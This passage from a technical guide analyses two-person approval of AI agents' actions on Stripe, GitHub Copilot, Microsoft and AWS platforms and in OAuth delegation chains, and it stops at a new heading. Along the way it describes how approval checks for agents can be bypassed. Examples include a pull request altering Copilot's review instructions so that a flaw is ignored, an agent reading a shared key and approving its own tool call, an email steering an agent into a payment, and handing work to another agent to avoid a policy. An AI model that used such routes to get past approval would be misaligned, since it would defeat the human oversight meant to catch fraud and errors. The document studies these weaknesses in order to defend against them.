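Stripe doesn't explain whether the person behind an agent may approve its requests in an account with several members. It says users can't approve their own requests, but a request made with an agent key comes from the key. Stripe doesn't describe any link between the key and the person instructing the agent, so if Alice is one of the designated reviewers, she can probably approve her own agent's refund.

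Letting the person behind an agent approve its action would weaken a control that works well for people. Suppose a rule requires approval for every refund above €500, whoever makes it, and both Alice and Bob are reviewers. If Alice enters a refund herself, Bob has to approve it, but if she tells her agent to enter the same refund, she may be able to approve it alone.

A company can avoid this by choosing a reviewer who doesn't instruct any agent that makes refunds. It should name that person individually rather than choose a role, because anyone given the role later would also become a reviewer. If Alice and Bob both run such agents, a third person would be the simplest choice. Alice and Bob may not be able to review refunds made by each other's agents, because Stripe allows only one active rule to apply to a given action.

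Stripe supports approval rules for outbound payments only when an agent's key is used to make them. If Alice's agent pays the €18,000 supplier invoice this way, Bob can be the required reviewer. If Alice makes the same payment by hand, no approval rule applies. A company that wants a second person to check all supplier payments has to restrict who can make them by hand or use another system.

### GitHub doesn't count the requester's approval

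On GitHub, a developer proposes a change to a project's code by opening a pull request. Other developers review it, and the project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges it into the main version. Suppose a developer named Alice asks Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent) to fix a bug. The agent writes the code, opens a pull request and asks Alice to review it.

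GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that approval from someone in Alice's position won't count toward the required number and that another reviewer, such as Bob, must approve the pull request. A fuller explanation from May 2026 makes clear that GitHub still lets Alice approve it, so she can record that she is satisfied with the fix.

The rule was stricter at first. In July 2025, if a project required approvals, GitHub didn't let the person who had assigned an issue to Copilot approve the resulting pull request at all. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* still describes the rule that way. Both versions require approval from someone other than Alice.

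To apply this rule, GitHub has to know who gave the agent its task. According to GitHub's *Application card*, Copilot is the author of each commit (a saved set of changes), and the human who started the task is listed as co-author. Each commit also links to a log of the agent's session. Since June 2026, automatically generated release notes have credited both, for example as "@monalisa with @copilot" (GitHub, *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests*, 2026). Stripe describes nothing similar for agent keys.

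GitHub's rule wouldn't work for Erin's refunds. If Stripe refused to count her approval, every request from her agent would expire after 14 days. A developer who works alone on GitHub can have the same problem if they require an approval for each pull request, because nobody else can approve Copilot's work. They can turn the requirement off and still have a check on the agent, since GitHub doesn't let Copilot in the cloud merge pull requests. A person has to merge them, and can read the code first.

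Stripe's exception therefore makes sense for one-person accounts but seems hard to justify elsewhere. Stripe could keep it for Erin and, in larger companies, stop the person behind the agent from approving its actions, but it would first have to record who that person is.

GitHub's rule has a weakness too. As written, it excludes only the person who asked for the pull request. But anyone with write access to the project, including Bob, can mention Copilot in a comment and ask it to change the code. If Bob redesigns half of the fix this way and then approves it, he is partly checking his own work.

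GitHub has a separate approval for workflows, the automated scripts that test a project's code and may have access to its passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that these scripts don't run on Copilot's changes until a human clicks a button, unless an administrator has turned this check off. Anyone with write access can click the button, including Alice, so the check doesn't require a second person.

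### Can Copilot be the other reviewer?

GitHub also offers Copilot code review, an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests. At the end of August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended its automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. A few days later, GitHub gave administrators an option, off by default, to count the AI reviewer's approvals toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

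With both features in use, Copilot might write Alice's fix and also approve it. GitHub says Copilot's approval satisfies the requirement the same way a teammate's would, but doesn't specify whether this includes pull requests that Copilot wrote. If it does, Alice could merge the fix without involving anyone else, even though her own approval still doesn't count. Excluding the requester's approval preserves the two-person rule only if the other reviewer has to be a person.

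If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves a pull request, GitHub dismisses the approval, and Copilot has to review the code again. But Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so a pull request can alter the instructions for its own review. GitHub designed it this way so that developers can test new instructions before merging them, but someone could also add a line that tells Copilot to ignore a particular flaw. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and they should leave the instruction files out.

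GitHub advises developers to use Copilot's reviews to supplement human reviews, not replace them. A project that needs a second person's approval can keep Copilot's approvals turned off or require two approvals. Alice's approval doesn't count and Copilot can supply only one, so another person has to approve unless the project lets another bot do so.

### Why changes to the rules need approval too

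An approval rule gives little protection if the person it restricts can edit it. Suppose Alice is an administrator of her company's Stripe account. She could raise the refund threshold from €500 to €5,000, refund €4,000 and then restore the old threshold. She could also add herself as a reviewer and approve her agent's requests.

Stripe therefore lets a company require approval whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an approval rule. If Bob is the reviewer, he reviews Alice's new threshold before it takes effect. He must also approve any deletion of the rule that gives him this power.

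It's less clear whether Alice could switch a rule off. Stripe records activating and deactivating a rule as separate events in the account's security history, but it doesn't list them among the actions that can require approval, though it may treat them as changes to the rule. A company should test this, because if deactivation needs no approval, Alice could switch the refund rule off for five minutes, and Bob would find out only if he read the history.

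If everyone with the Administrator role may approve refunds, Alice could also invite another of her own email addresses as an administrator and approve the refund from that account. OASIS warns about similar duplicate accounts. A rule that requires approval for new administrators lets Bob stop this. Stripe doesn't offer the same rule for invitations to other roles, so a company that lets all its support specialists approve refunds is still exposed to duplicate accounts.

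Erin can't protect the rules from herself this way, because her account allows only rules for agent keys. That does little harm, since she is the only person whose decisions the rules could restrict.

GitHub recommends a similar protection for the files that contain Copilot's instructions and connect it to outside tools. A project can assign these files to a team and require its approval for every edit. Otherwise, a pull request that appears to fix a bug could also give the agent access to a new tool, and a reviewer who looked only at the fix might miss the added access.

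## Microsoft and AWS agent platforms: who may resume a paused tool call?

Stripe and GitHub can decide whose approval counts because they run the service that carries out the action. A company that builds its own agent usually starts from a general framework. The framework can pause a tool call and wait for an answer, but the company has to write the code that decides who may answer.

Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both leave it to the customer's code to stop Alice from approving her own agent's payment. Microsoft offers Agent Framework, a library for building agents in C# or Python, and Foundry Agent Service, which hosts agents in its Azure cloud. AWS has several ways to pause an agent in its cloud.

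### How Agent Framework pauses a payment

In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the developer marks a Python function with `approval_mode="always_require"`. Microsoft's example looks up the weather. Adapted to Alice's payment, the code is roughly:

```
@tool(approval_mode="always_require")
def pay_invoice(account: str, amount: int) -> str:
    return bank.pay(account, amount)

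task = "Pay invoice 4471."
result = await agent.run(task)

request = result.user_input_requests[0]
approved = ask_for_approval(request.function_call)  # True or False

final = await agent.run([
    task,
    Message(role="assistant", contents=[request]),
    Message(role="user", contents=[request.create_response(approved)]),
])
```

The developer has to write `ask_for_approval`. The payment then goes through these steps:

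1. The model reads the task and tries to call `pay_invoice` with the supplier's account number and €18,000.
2. The framework doesn't run the function. It ends the run and returns an approval request, which contains the function's name and arguments, instead of a final answer.
3. The application shows these details to somebody and gets a yes or no.
4. The application turns the answer into a response with `create_response(True)` or `create_response(False)`.
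5. It starts a new run with the original task, the approval request and the response. If it keeps a session object, it only has to send the response.
6. If the answer was `True`, the framework runs the function and the agent reports the result. The agent may then try another call that needs approval, so the application has to check for new requests after every run.

The "pause" is therefore a gap between two runs, and no program has to stay open while somebody decides.

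The setting applies to the whole function, so it pauses even a €12 payment. To apply the company's €10,000 threshold, the application could answer small requests automatically or consult a decision point. Microsoft has published a reference design for the second option, in which an enforcement point gets one of four answers before any tool runs: `ALLOW`, `DENY`, `REQUIRE_APPROVAL` or `MASK`. OpenAI's framework has a more flexible setting, `needsApproval`, which accepts a function, so a developer can pause only some calls to a tool (Holloran, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*).

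Microsoft's shorter examples set the approval answer to `True` in the code, with a comment to replace that value with real input. If the developer forgets, the payment tool pauses and then runs without anyone's approval.

### Who sent the answer?

The developer passes only `True` or `False` to `create_response`, which doesn't identify who answered. Microsoft calls the person who answers "the user", and the application returns the answer in a message with the role `user`. This suits a chat assistant, where the same person gives the task and confirms each step. But if Bob answers instead of Alice, the response looks the same.

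Hosting the agent in Foundry solves only part of this. Bertram (2026), in *Azure Human Approvals*, sets three tests for an approval step:

- The run must stop before the tool executes, and stay stopped if the container restarts.
- The person who answers must have a named account in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service.
- A record must show what that person saw before approving.

Foundry passes the first test because it saves the agent's place between turns and can wait indefinitely. But it has no approver role or built-in approval record, so the application has to meet the other two. Stripe, by contrast, lets an administrator choose the reviewers in a rule.

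The application can't check the approver if it doesn't know who is calling. Foundry accepts either an Entra ID login or a key, a secret string that several people and programs may share. Foundry's access roles restrict only callers who log in, so any caller who uses a key has full access.

Suppose the application's resume endpoint, the web address that receives the answer and restarts the agent, accepts a shared key. Anyone who has the key can send `True`. That could be Alice, a developer who found the key in a settings file, or the agent if it can read that file. The approval screen may require Bob's login, but a caller with the key can skip the screen. The key alone can't identify who approved the payment.

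Bertram therefore tells developers to turn off keys before they build anything else. Azure may keep accepting an old key for minutes or sometimes hours afterward, so he recommends sending a request with that key to confirm that Azure rejects it.

An Entra ID login identifies the caller but doesn't establish whether that person may approve this payment. The minimum role Bertram lists for an approver is Foundry User, a general role that Alice may also have. The application therefore needs its own list of approvers, and it has to check that the person who answers isn't the person who started the task. It should save Alice's identifier when the first run starts, because Bob may answer days later in a different session.

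Bob may also answer through a web page whose server calls Foundry with its own account. Foundry then receives a valid login for the server rather than for Bob, so the server must get Bob's identity from his login to the page. If it accepts a name typed into a form, Alice can enter Bob's name.

Approvals can also fail when one agent delegates work to another. Forum user reshmisreedharan (2025) reported in *Azure AI foundry SDK-Tool Approval Not Triggered When Using ConnectedAgentTool() Between Agents* that approvals worked when each agent ran alone. When a main agent called the others, the approval step never appeared, and the run stalled and then ended. This is a single report from more than a year ago, but it's a good reason to test approvals through the whole chain of agents.

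### What can change while a call waits

Developers also have to decide what an application does if nobody answers. El Bruno (2026) built a sample for Agent Framework, described in *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*, that treats silence as a refusal. The user gets five attempts of five seconds each, and then the program denies the call. One denial applies for the rest of the prompt, so the agent can't keep asking until somebody approves.

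Those limits suit a person at the keyboard, but Bob may need until Monday to respond. Microsoft gives the example of an engineer who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and wants to review the agent's plan at a desk in the morning. By then, the cloud service may have shut down or replaced the process running the agent, so the application has to save its state somewhere that survives a restart. AuthZEN's task handle serves a similar purpose in a form that different vendors' products can share.

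Microsoft's equipment maintenance sample saves the workflow at a checkpoint and requests approval through an external system. When the workflow resumes, it reads the answer from a JSON file. The sample keeps the checkpoint in memory, which a restart would erase, so a real system needs to store it in a database or something similar. That system must also protect the JSON file, because anyone who can edit it can approve the action.

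Saving only `approved=true` isn't enough. In *Day 23｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, the Taiwanese blogger 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026) lists what can go wrong, including self-approval, reused approvals, swapped actions, an approver from one organisation approving another's transaction, and an approval that still works after the approver has lost the right to approve.

The blogger's remedy, like the EMILIA Protocol's, makes each approval single-use and ties it to a hash of the complete action. The program has to recheck the current state, use up the approval and carry out the action in a single database transaction, so that nothing can change between steps. In a test, the blogger altered either the resource or the source of the proposal after approval, and the program rejected both changes before the tool had any effect. The approvers were made up, so the test is evidence for the approval binding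 but not for the login that has to identify Bob.

Holloran recommends similar protections for any framework. The application should check the approver's permissions again just before the tool runs, and use the tool call's identifier to prevent the same action from happening twice. It should also record who approved what and when.

He says the person who clicks "Approve" must be allowed to do the action themselves, which stops a junior employee from approving a $5,000 refund they couldn't issue by hand. This rule needs a change for maker-checker. Alice is allowed to start supplier payments, so she passes the test for her own agent's payment. Bob might fail it, because some companies let finance managers release payments but not enter them. The application should check that the approver has permission to approve and, separately, that they aren't the initiator.

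Holloran suggests recording what Bob saw as a summary that ordinary code calculates from the tool's arguments and the company's database. His example, "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", makes the error obvious. The agent's own explanation, such as "I'm processing the customer's refund", would hide it. An application that saves this summary with the decision can later show an auditor what was on the screen.

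### Three ways to get an answer on AWS

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes three main patterns. Two are features of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents: user confirmation and return of control. The third is the callback in Step Functions, which runs multi-step workflows.

| Pattern | What the application receives | Approver AWS has in mind |
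|---|---|---|
| User confirmation | The function's name and parameter values, for a yes or no | The application's user |
| Return of control | The function call itself, which the application can check, change, reject or show to someone | The application's user |
| Workflow callback | A task token that can resume the workflow | A separate reviewer |

With user confirmation, a developer chooses which functions pause for an answer. Return of control applies to a whole group of actions. It lets the application do more, including change a payment after Bob has approved it, so the application should ask him again if it changes anything important.

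The callback is the natural choice for Alice's payment. When the workflow reaches the approval step, it issues a task token and pauses. The approval application receives the token and shows the payment to Bob. If he approves, the application sends the token back with `SendTaskSuccess`, and the workflow continues. If he rejects the payment, the application sends `SendTaskFailure`.

But none of the three patterns requires a second person's approval. An application that uses return of control could send the call to Bob, and one that uses the callback could let Alice answer. The approval application typically holds the credentials and answers Step Functions on the reviewer's behalf, so it has to exclude Alice. AWS also tells companies to log the reviewer's identity in that application, because the workflow's history may not include it.

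AWS allows several ways to deliver the token, including email. If the message contains a link, the linked page must require a login and deny Alice access, like the approval page in the OAuth transaction challenge.

The callback also lets a company set a deadline. If Bob doesn't answer in time, the workflow can contact another reviewer, notify management or block the payment. The rule against self-approval also has to apply to the replacement reviewer. Otherwise, if Alice is Bob's deputy, she could wait for the deadline and approve the payment herself. With the two Bedrock patterns, the application has to handle deadlines itself.

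AWS suggests letting agents read data without approval and having one reviewer approve low-risk changes. It suggests stricter approval for payments and deletions, which may mean several reviewers or just one. The "one reviewer" could be Alice, just as the Financial Stability Board's "human approval" could come from her. For decisions that need several people, AWS also offers Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, which can keep an approval task running in the background for hours.

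AWS is clearer about standing approvals. A reviewer can approve a routine operation once for future use, but only for a specific command, resource or pattern of parameters. AWS advises against approving all future operations of one type without such limits. That advice would rule out the seven-day approval for a whole class of CRM tools in AuthZEN's example, unless the approval also restricted the parameters.

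### Saving the whole call

Any call the application resumes needs to be the one Bob reviewed. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, build this requirement into the software that runs the tools. Their design comes from a work-order system with 85 tools, 20 of which require approval.

When a call needs approval, the system saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records it refers to and the risk assessment. It sends a request to the designated approvers and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval, so the agent can do other work. After approval, the system loads the saved call and continues from the same point. The agent doesn't resubmit the parameters, so it can't change them, as with a refund that Stripe holds. If an approver refuses, the agent receives their reason.

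The drawback is that the system checks permissions before it requests approval and, after approval, runs the action without the re-evaluation that the AuthZEN profile requires.

Pan and Hou describe the choice of approver in less detail. They say the system finds approvers through each tool's permission policy, but the policy format they give has no field for an approver. Their approval steps also don't check whether the approver is the person behind the agent.

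The system decides which calls to stop by giving each tool a base risk of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical) and adjusting it for the particular call. The result always stays between 0 and 3, and a score of 2 or more requires approval. Some of the adjustments would affect Alice's payment:

| Factor | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| More than 10 records affected | +1 |
| The action can't be undone | +1 |
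| Exactly one record affected | −1 |
| Only the user's own store affected | −1 |

Suppose a payment tool has a base risk of 2. A single payment that can't be undone and affects only Alice's own store gets a score of 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is medium risk and doesn't require approval. The adjustments don't depend on the amount, so a payment of €18,000 gets the same score as one of €12. A company should use the separate `approval_required` setting for such a tool, or add a rule for large amounts.

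Pan and Hou tested the full design on 50 tasks. With the same language model, an agent completed 44 tasks using their tools and 32 using conventional ones. The design also changes how agents search for records and recover from errors, so this result doesn't show whether the approval step helped. The closest evidence on that step comes from four weeks of use, in which the system unnecessarily raised the risk level of 23 of 1,247 calls that could change data. That false alarm rate is low, but it doesn't show how many dangerous calls went ahead without approval.

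### How common is approval by a second person?

The best available count, from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, covers approval in general. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, as of April 2026. They drew the papers from leading conferences since 2022 and a preprint server, and chose widely used products for coding, operating a computer and business tasks, including Microsoft Agent Framework and Amazon Bedrock Agents. They relied on public sources such as documentation, engineering blogs and incident reports, so they may have missed undisclosed features.

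Two researchers independently classified a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on a set of categories. One then classified the rest, and the other spot-checked the work. They found runtime approval, in which someone approves or rejects individual actions while the agent works, in 15 of the 21 products but only 5 of the papers.

These figures don't show how many products let a company require a second person's approval. Wang and colleagues define runtime approval as *users* approving or rejecting actions, so the definition includes a coding tool that asks a developer to confirm their own agent's command. Far fewer than 15 of the 21 products may be able to require a second person, and fewer still may be able to check that the approver isn't the initiator.

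Wang and colleagues also found no product in their survey that adjusts its approval requests to the risk of each action. Pan and Hou describe such a system in their own product, so the idea is in use, though perhaps not in the widely used products surveyed.

Wang and colleagues argue that agents need human approval because only people can reliably say what they want an agent to do. This probably explains why so many frameworks ask the user for approval. But Bob's approval is still needed, because Alice's confirmation can't stop a fraud that she intends.

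## One payment traced from Alice's request to Bob's approval

Microsoft's and AWS's frameworks can pause a payment, but the application has to determine who started it. This is fairly easy when Alice's own agent makes the payment. It is harder when her purchasing agent has to pass the €18,000 invoice to a separate payment agent, which alone has access to the bank. The component that checks Bob's approval then has to trace the request back to Alice through both agents.

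### The identities at each step

Suppose the company uses OAuth tokens to identify people and agents, and the AuthZEN profile to request approvals. The payment goes through seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Subject | Actors, latest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice logs in and tells her purchasing agent to pay invoice 4471 | Alice | None |
| 2 | The purchasing agent gets a token to act for her | Alice | Purchasing agent |
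| 3 | The payment agent takes over the task and gets a new token | Alice | Payment agent, purchasing agent |
| 4 | The payment agent tries to pay, and the decision point returns a requestable denial | Alice | Payment agent, purchasing agent |
| 5 | Bob logs in, reads the request and approves it | Bob | None |
| 6 | The enforcement point repeats the request and attaches Bob's approval | Alice | Payment agent, purchasing agent |
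| 7 | The decision point returns `true`, and the payment agent pays | Alice | Payment agent, purchasing agent |

Step 3 uses OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a standard for swapping one token for another. The payment agent sends the company's authorization server the token it received from the purchasing agent, plus a credential that proves its own identity. The new token has these main fields, which OAuth calls claims:

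```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "employee-1041",
  "sub_profile": "user",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
      "sub": "purchasing-agent",
      "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Employee 1041 is Alice. The outer `act` claim identifies the agent making the current call, and the nested one identifies the agent that had the task before. A third agent would add another outer `act` claim, and Alice would remain the subject.

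The original standard allows this nesting but leaves many details unspecified. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes stricter rules. Each actor needs an `iss` value, which shows whose naming system its identifier belongs to, because two companies could each have a "payment-agent". When the server adds a new actor, it must keep the existing chain unchanged. If the chain gets longer than the server allows, the server must refuse the request instead of shortening the chain. The proposal is an individual draft from April 2026 and is set to expire on 1 November.

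Alice can still be missing from the record if the payment agent requests a token in its own name instead of exchanging the one it received. The new token is valid, but its subject is the payment agent and it has no `act` claim.

In the AuthZEN profile, McGuinness recommends that the approval record keep the identifier of the original denial so that an auditor can later connect steps 4 to 7. If the bank demanded the approval instead, using the transaction challenge that Rosomakho and colleagues propose, both agents would have to relay the challenge and the resulting token unchanged.

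### How far to trust the inner actor

The purchasing agent's entry is weaker evidence than the payment agent's. The payment agent has just proved its identity to the server, but the server may have copied the purchasing agent's entry from the earlier token. A service that reads the new token has to rely on the issuing server for the accuracy of the purchasing agent's entry.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) states that earlier actors "remain informational only" in the original standard. The Actor Profile bases its standard behaviour on the subject and the outermost actor. A company can also use the inner actors in its decisions, but McGuinness recommends that the server first validate each one the same way as the outermost actor.

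This matters for approvals because the inner actor may be the only link to someone who influenced the payment. The risk is small in Alice's case, since the company's own server dealt with both agents, but it is larger if a supplier's agent is in the chain. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes an optional addition in which each actor signs its own part of the chain, so a service wouldn't have to rely on the last server alone.

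### Does the approval requirement survive the handover?

Suppose the €10,000 limit is in the purchasing agent's policy, and the payment agent's policy requires no approval for any registered supplier. If the system checks only the policy of the agent that makes the call, Alice's agent can bypass Bob's approval by passing the invoice to the payment agent.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give a rule that prevents this. For each agent *i* and action *a*, they define H_i(a), which is 1 if the agent's policy requires human approval for that action and 0 if it doesn't. When agent *i* hands work to agent *j*, the combined requirement is:

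```
H_i→j(a) = H_i(a) OR H_j(a)
```

For the invoice, the purchasing agent's value is 1 and the payment agent's is 0. The combined value is 1, so the payment still needs approval.

The paper's Lemma 6 states that if any agent in a chain of any length requires approval, the action can't go ahead without evidence of approval. Each agent has a value of 1 if it requires approval and 0 if it doesn't. The system combines these values in order using "or", so once the result is 1, it stays 1. The algorithm checks the result before it lets the call proceed, and if the result is 1, it looks for the approval first. It may also refuse the call for a different reason, such as a chain that is too long.

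The lemma doesn't require the approver to be a different person, so it still holds if Alice approves the payment herself. The algorithm checks whether approval evidence exists for the action and the chain of agents, but not who gave the approval.

Tripathi and colleagues don't extend the method to cover this, but a company could. Each agent's policy would include a list of people who aren't allowed to approve, and each handover would merge the two agents' lists. Merging never removes a name, so by the same argument, Alice stays excluded however many agents handle her invoice. If the lists instead named permitted approvers, only people on every list could approve, and there might be no such person.

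The lemma also depends on correct values for H. Tripathi and colleagues tested their system on 612 sequences of agent actions. In 128 cases, an agent attempted an action with effects outside the system without the required human approval. The system stopped or held 121 of these and missed seven, mainly because an action had no tag marking it as risky. If nobody marks supplier payments as needing approval, H is 0 for every agent and the rule has no approval requirement to preserve. The system's support for queued approvals was also still under development, so the tests provide little evidence about a payment that waits three days for Bob.

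### Three rules for excluding the initiator

The algebra can ensure that somebody approves the payment, but the company still needs a rule that excludes Alice as the approver. Three plausible rules compare the approver with the calling agent, with the subject, or with every person behind the request. The following analysis of these rules is this reference's own.

```
agent_rule(call, approval):
    return approval.subject != call.actors[0]

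subject_rule(call, approval):
    return approval.subject != call.subject

people_rule(call, approval):
    return nobody is in both people_behind(call)
                        and people_behind(approval)

people_behind(request):
    people = {}
    for identity in [request.subject] + request.actors:
        found = registry.lookup(identity, request.task)
        if found is empty: refuse the payment
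        add found to people
    return people
```

The agent rule is the easiest to apply because the token always includes the first actor, but it almost never excludes anyone. It stops the payment agent from approving its own call, which any sensible system would already prevent.

The subject rule needs only one more field. It works well if the subject is always a person and each person has one identifier.

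The people rule needs a registry that links each account to an employee and each agent to the people who control it. The company has to build and maintain this registry. For Alice's payment, the registry links both the subject and the purchasing agent to Alice. It links the payment agent to Dana, who maintains that agent and could change how it behaves. The rule therefore bars Alice and Dana from approving the payment but allows Bob to approve it.

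The people rule also looks up the people behind the approval, because an approval can have a subject and actors too. If a deputy or an agent answers on Bob's behalf, the rule checks both Bob and whoever is behind the answer.

The company's decision point or approval service is the best place for this rule. The bank could apply it only if the company shared its registry, or at least the employee numbers the registry returned.

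### Eligibility, a fresh login and approval binding

Excluding the initiator isn't enough, since a colleague in marketing is also a different person from Alice. The full check looks like this:

```
may_pay(call, approval, now):
    require people_rule(call, approval)
    require approval.subject in eligible_approvers(call, now)
    require approval.time - approval.login_time <= 5 minutes
    require approval.action_hash == hash(call.action)
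    require now < approval.expires
    require mark_used(approval.id)   # fails if already used
```

The eligibility check uses the list of approvers at the time of payment, so Bob's approval stops counting if he moves to another department before then.

The login check applies step-up authentication to Bob, which makes it harder for someone else to approve a payment from a laptop he left unlocked. The five-minute limit is arbitrary, and a company could require a new login for each large payment.

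The hash binds Bob's approval to this payment and should cover at least the amount, the recipient's account number and the invoice number. Marking the approval as used comes last, so that a request that fails an earlier check doesn't use it up. The company still has to check the payment against its other policies again before it pays.

### The rules applied to seven variants

In this example, only Alice and Bob may approve large payments. Alice therefore always passes the eligibility check, and whether her approval counts depends on the rule that compares her with the initiator. "Accepts" means that the approval counts under that rule.

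| Variant | Agent rule | Subject rule | People rule | Can identity data settle it? | Can anyone approve under a strict rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice approves | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Yes | Yes, Bob |
| Alice approves from a second account | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects if the registry links the account to her | Not if the registry is wrong | Yes, Bob |
| The agent runs under a service account, and Alice approves | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects if a record links the task to her | Only with a record of each task | Nobody, if the rule excludes everyone who uses the account and Bob is one of them |
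| A scheduled job has no live user, and Alice, who set it up, approves | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects if the registry lists her | No, the company must decide who counts | Nobody, if Bob has also edited the job |
| Bob has delegated his approvals to Alice, who answers for him | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Yes, if the approval identifies both | Nobody while Bob is away |
| Bob's own agent answers for him | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Only if the agent uses its own credential | Yes, Bob in person |
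| Bob approves a payment that his own message prompted | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | No | Nobody, if the rule excludes Bob as well as Alice |

The agent rule accepts all seven approvals, so it is close to useless as maker-checker. The subject rule catches only the simplest case. The people rule is clearly the best, but it misses the last two variants and needs good records to catch the three that involve accounts and schedules.

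### Second accounts, service accounts and schedules

OASIS's warning about duplicate accounts applies here, and the Actor Profile makes the problem easier to overlook. McGuinness says that software must treat two identifiers as different unless the company has configured a rule linking them, and that similar names aren't enough. This default is sensible for granting access, because a stranger called Alice shouldn't get Alice's permissions, but it is wrong for maker-checker, because the software would treat Alice's unlinked second account as a second person.

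The people rule avoids this by rejecting any account that the registry can't match to an employee. The rule still fails if the registry is wrong. If Alice can create employee records, she could invent a colleague, create an account for that person and use it to approve her own payment. The data would show two people, and only a check outside the identity system, such as a review of the payroll, would reveal the fraud.

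A service account causes trouble because it becomes the subject in place of Alice. The registry could return one of three answers for such an account:

- **The account's owner.** If that is Dana, the rule excludes her and lets Alice approve her own payment.
- **Everyone who may use the account.** This excludes Alice, but it also excludes Bob if he sometimes uses the same agent.
- **The person who started this task.** This excludes the right person, but the company has to record it when the task begins.

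The last option is the most useful, and *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes one way to get the record. Each user signs every message to an agent, using a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, a single-use number and the time. A gateway outside the agent's computer checks the signature and links the session to that user. Each tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message, so the gateway can trace the instruction to Alice whichever account the agent runs under.

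The gateway only allows or refuses calls, so the company would need to add the approval step. It should copy Alice's identity into the approval request at the start, because a verified message stays active for a limited time and may lapse before Bob answers.

This method doesn't help with a scheduled job, because nobody sends a message before each run. The registry can list the person who created the job, but that person may have left the company a year ago. Excluding them would then have no effect, so the rule would let Alice approve the payment even if she changed the supplier's account number last week.

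A reasonable policy is to bar everyone who created the job or changed what it pays from approving its payments. If there are only two approvers, this can exclude both. The company could instead apply maker-checker to the schedule. Alice would propose the recipients and a maximum amount, and Bob would approve them once. Two people would then have agreed to payments within those limits, and any change to the schedule would need approval from someone who didn't make the change.

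### When someone else answers for Bob

Companies often let managers name a deputy to cover their holidays. Suppose Bob names Alice, and the approval system issues her a token with Bob as the subject and Alice as the actor. If Alice uses it to approve her own payment, a rule that checks only the subject accepts the approval as Bob's. The people rule rejects it because Alice both requested and approved the payment.

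Alice can still use Bob's authority to approve a payment that Carol's agent started, because neither Bob nor Alice is behind that request. But if Bob's agent starts a payment, the people rule stops Alice from approving it as his deputy. That seems right, because she would be using Bob's authority to approve a payment he initiated.

All this depends on the approval identifying Alice if she is the one who answers. If Bob gives her his password, her approval is recorded as his, and no rule based on identity data can be used to detect this. A login that requires Bob's fingerprint or a security key he carries makes such sharing harder, but he could still leave the key with her.

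A different problem arises if Bob tells his agent to clear his approval queue while he is in meetings. The agent's approval of Alice's payment satisfies the people rule because the only person behind it is Bob, who is a different person from Alice, even though he may never have seen the payment.

If the assistant has its own credential, the token lists it as an actor with the type `ai_agent`. A company that wants people to approve in person can require every identity in the approval to have the type `user`. The type is optional in the Actor Profile, so the company has to handle tokens that lack it. McGuinness forbids software from guessing a missing type and recommends applying the stricter policy when the type is unknown, which here means refusing the approval.

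An assistant that controls Bob's browser is harder to detect, because it can click "approve" in his logged-in session and the approval looks the same as one from Bob. The fresh-login check helps if the login requires a physical action, such as touching a security key. A stored password wouldn't help much, because the assistant may be able to fill it in.

### When Bob wrote the message

Bob may also have prompted the request. Suppose he emails Alice asking her to pay invoice 4471. Alice checks the invoice, tells her agent to pay it, and Bob approves. Two people have looked at the payment, although Bob is less independent than he appears in the record. Some companies would accept this, since managers often ask their staff to buy things.

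The problem is worse if the purchasing agent reads Alice's mailbox and acts on messages without asking her. Bob writes the email, the agent starts the payment under Alice's name, and Bob approves it. Bob has made the payment alone, but the token lists Alice and two agents, so all three rules accept his approval, and an auditor looking for two different people finds Alice and Bob.

Kodathala's signed messages don't solve this. If Bob sent an instruction in Alice's session, the gateway would reject him as a different user. But an email that the agent reads is only text, and the resulting call uses Alice's authority. Kodathala acknowledges that identity binding doesn't stop text that works through the active user's own permissions. The only remaining protection is the limits on that user's calls, such as a list of permitted recipients.

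Those limits can be useful. In a simulated banking test, the gateway blocked all seven calls that attackers had induced, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. A fake invoice from a registered supplier might still pass, and Bob's request would too if the supplier is already on the list.

The company could record which emails and documents the agent read before it proposed the payment, and show that list to the approver. It could also bar anyone who wrote one of them from approving. This would exclude Bob because of his email, but it would also exclude a manager who wrote the company's purchasing guide or once commented on the invoice. If the agent reads widely, there might be almost nobody left who could approve. A more practical rule is to ask for another approver only when the agent's task came from a message the proposed approver wrote, rather than from Alice's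 direct instruction.

Even perfect records of accounts, tasks and messages wouldn't prevent collusion. Alice and Bob could agree to pay a fake supplier and split the money. The payment would satisfy every rule because they are two different people, both logins are genuine and the approval matches the payment. Requiring a third person's approval would force them to recruit another accomplice, but it wouldn't rule out collusion.

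### When nobody is left to approve

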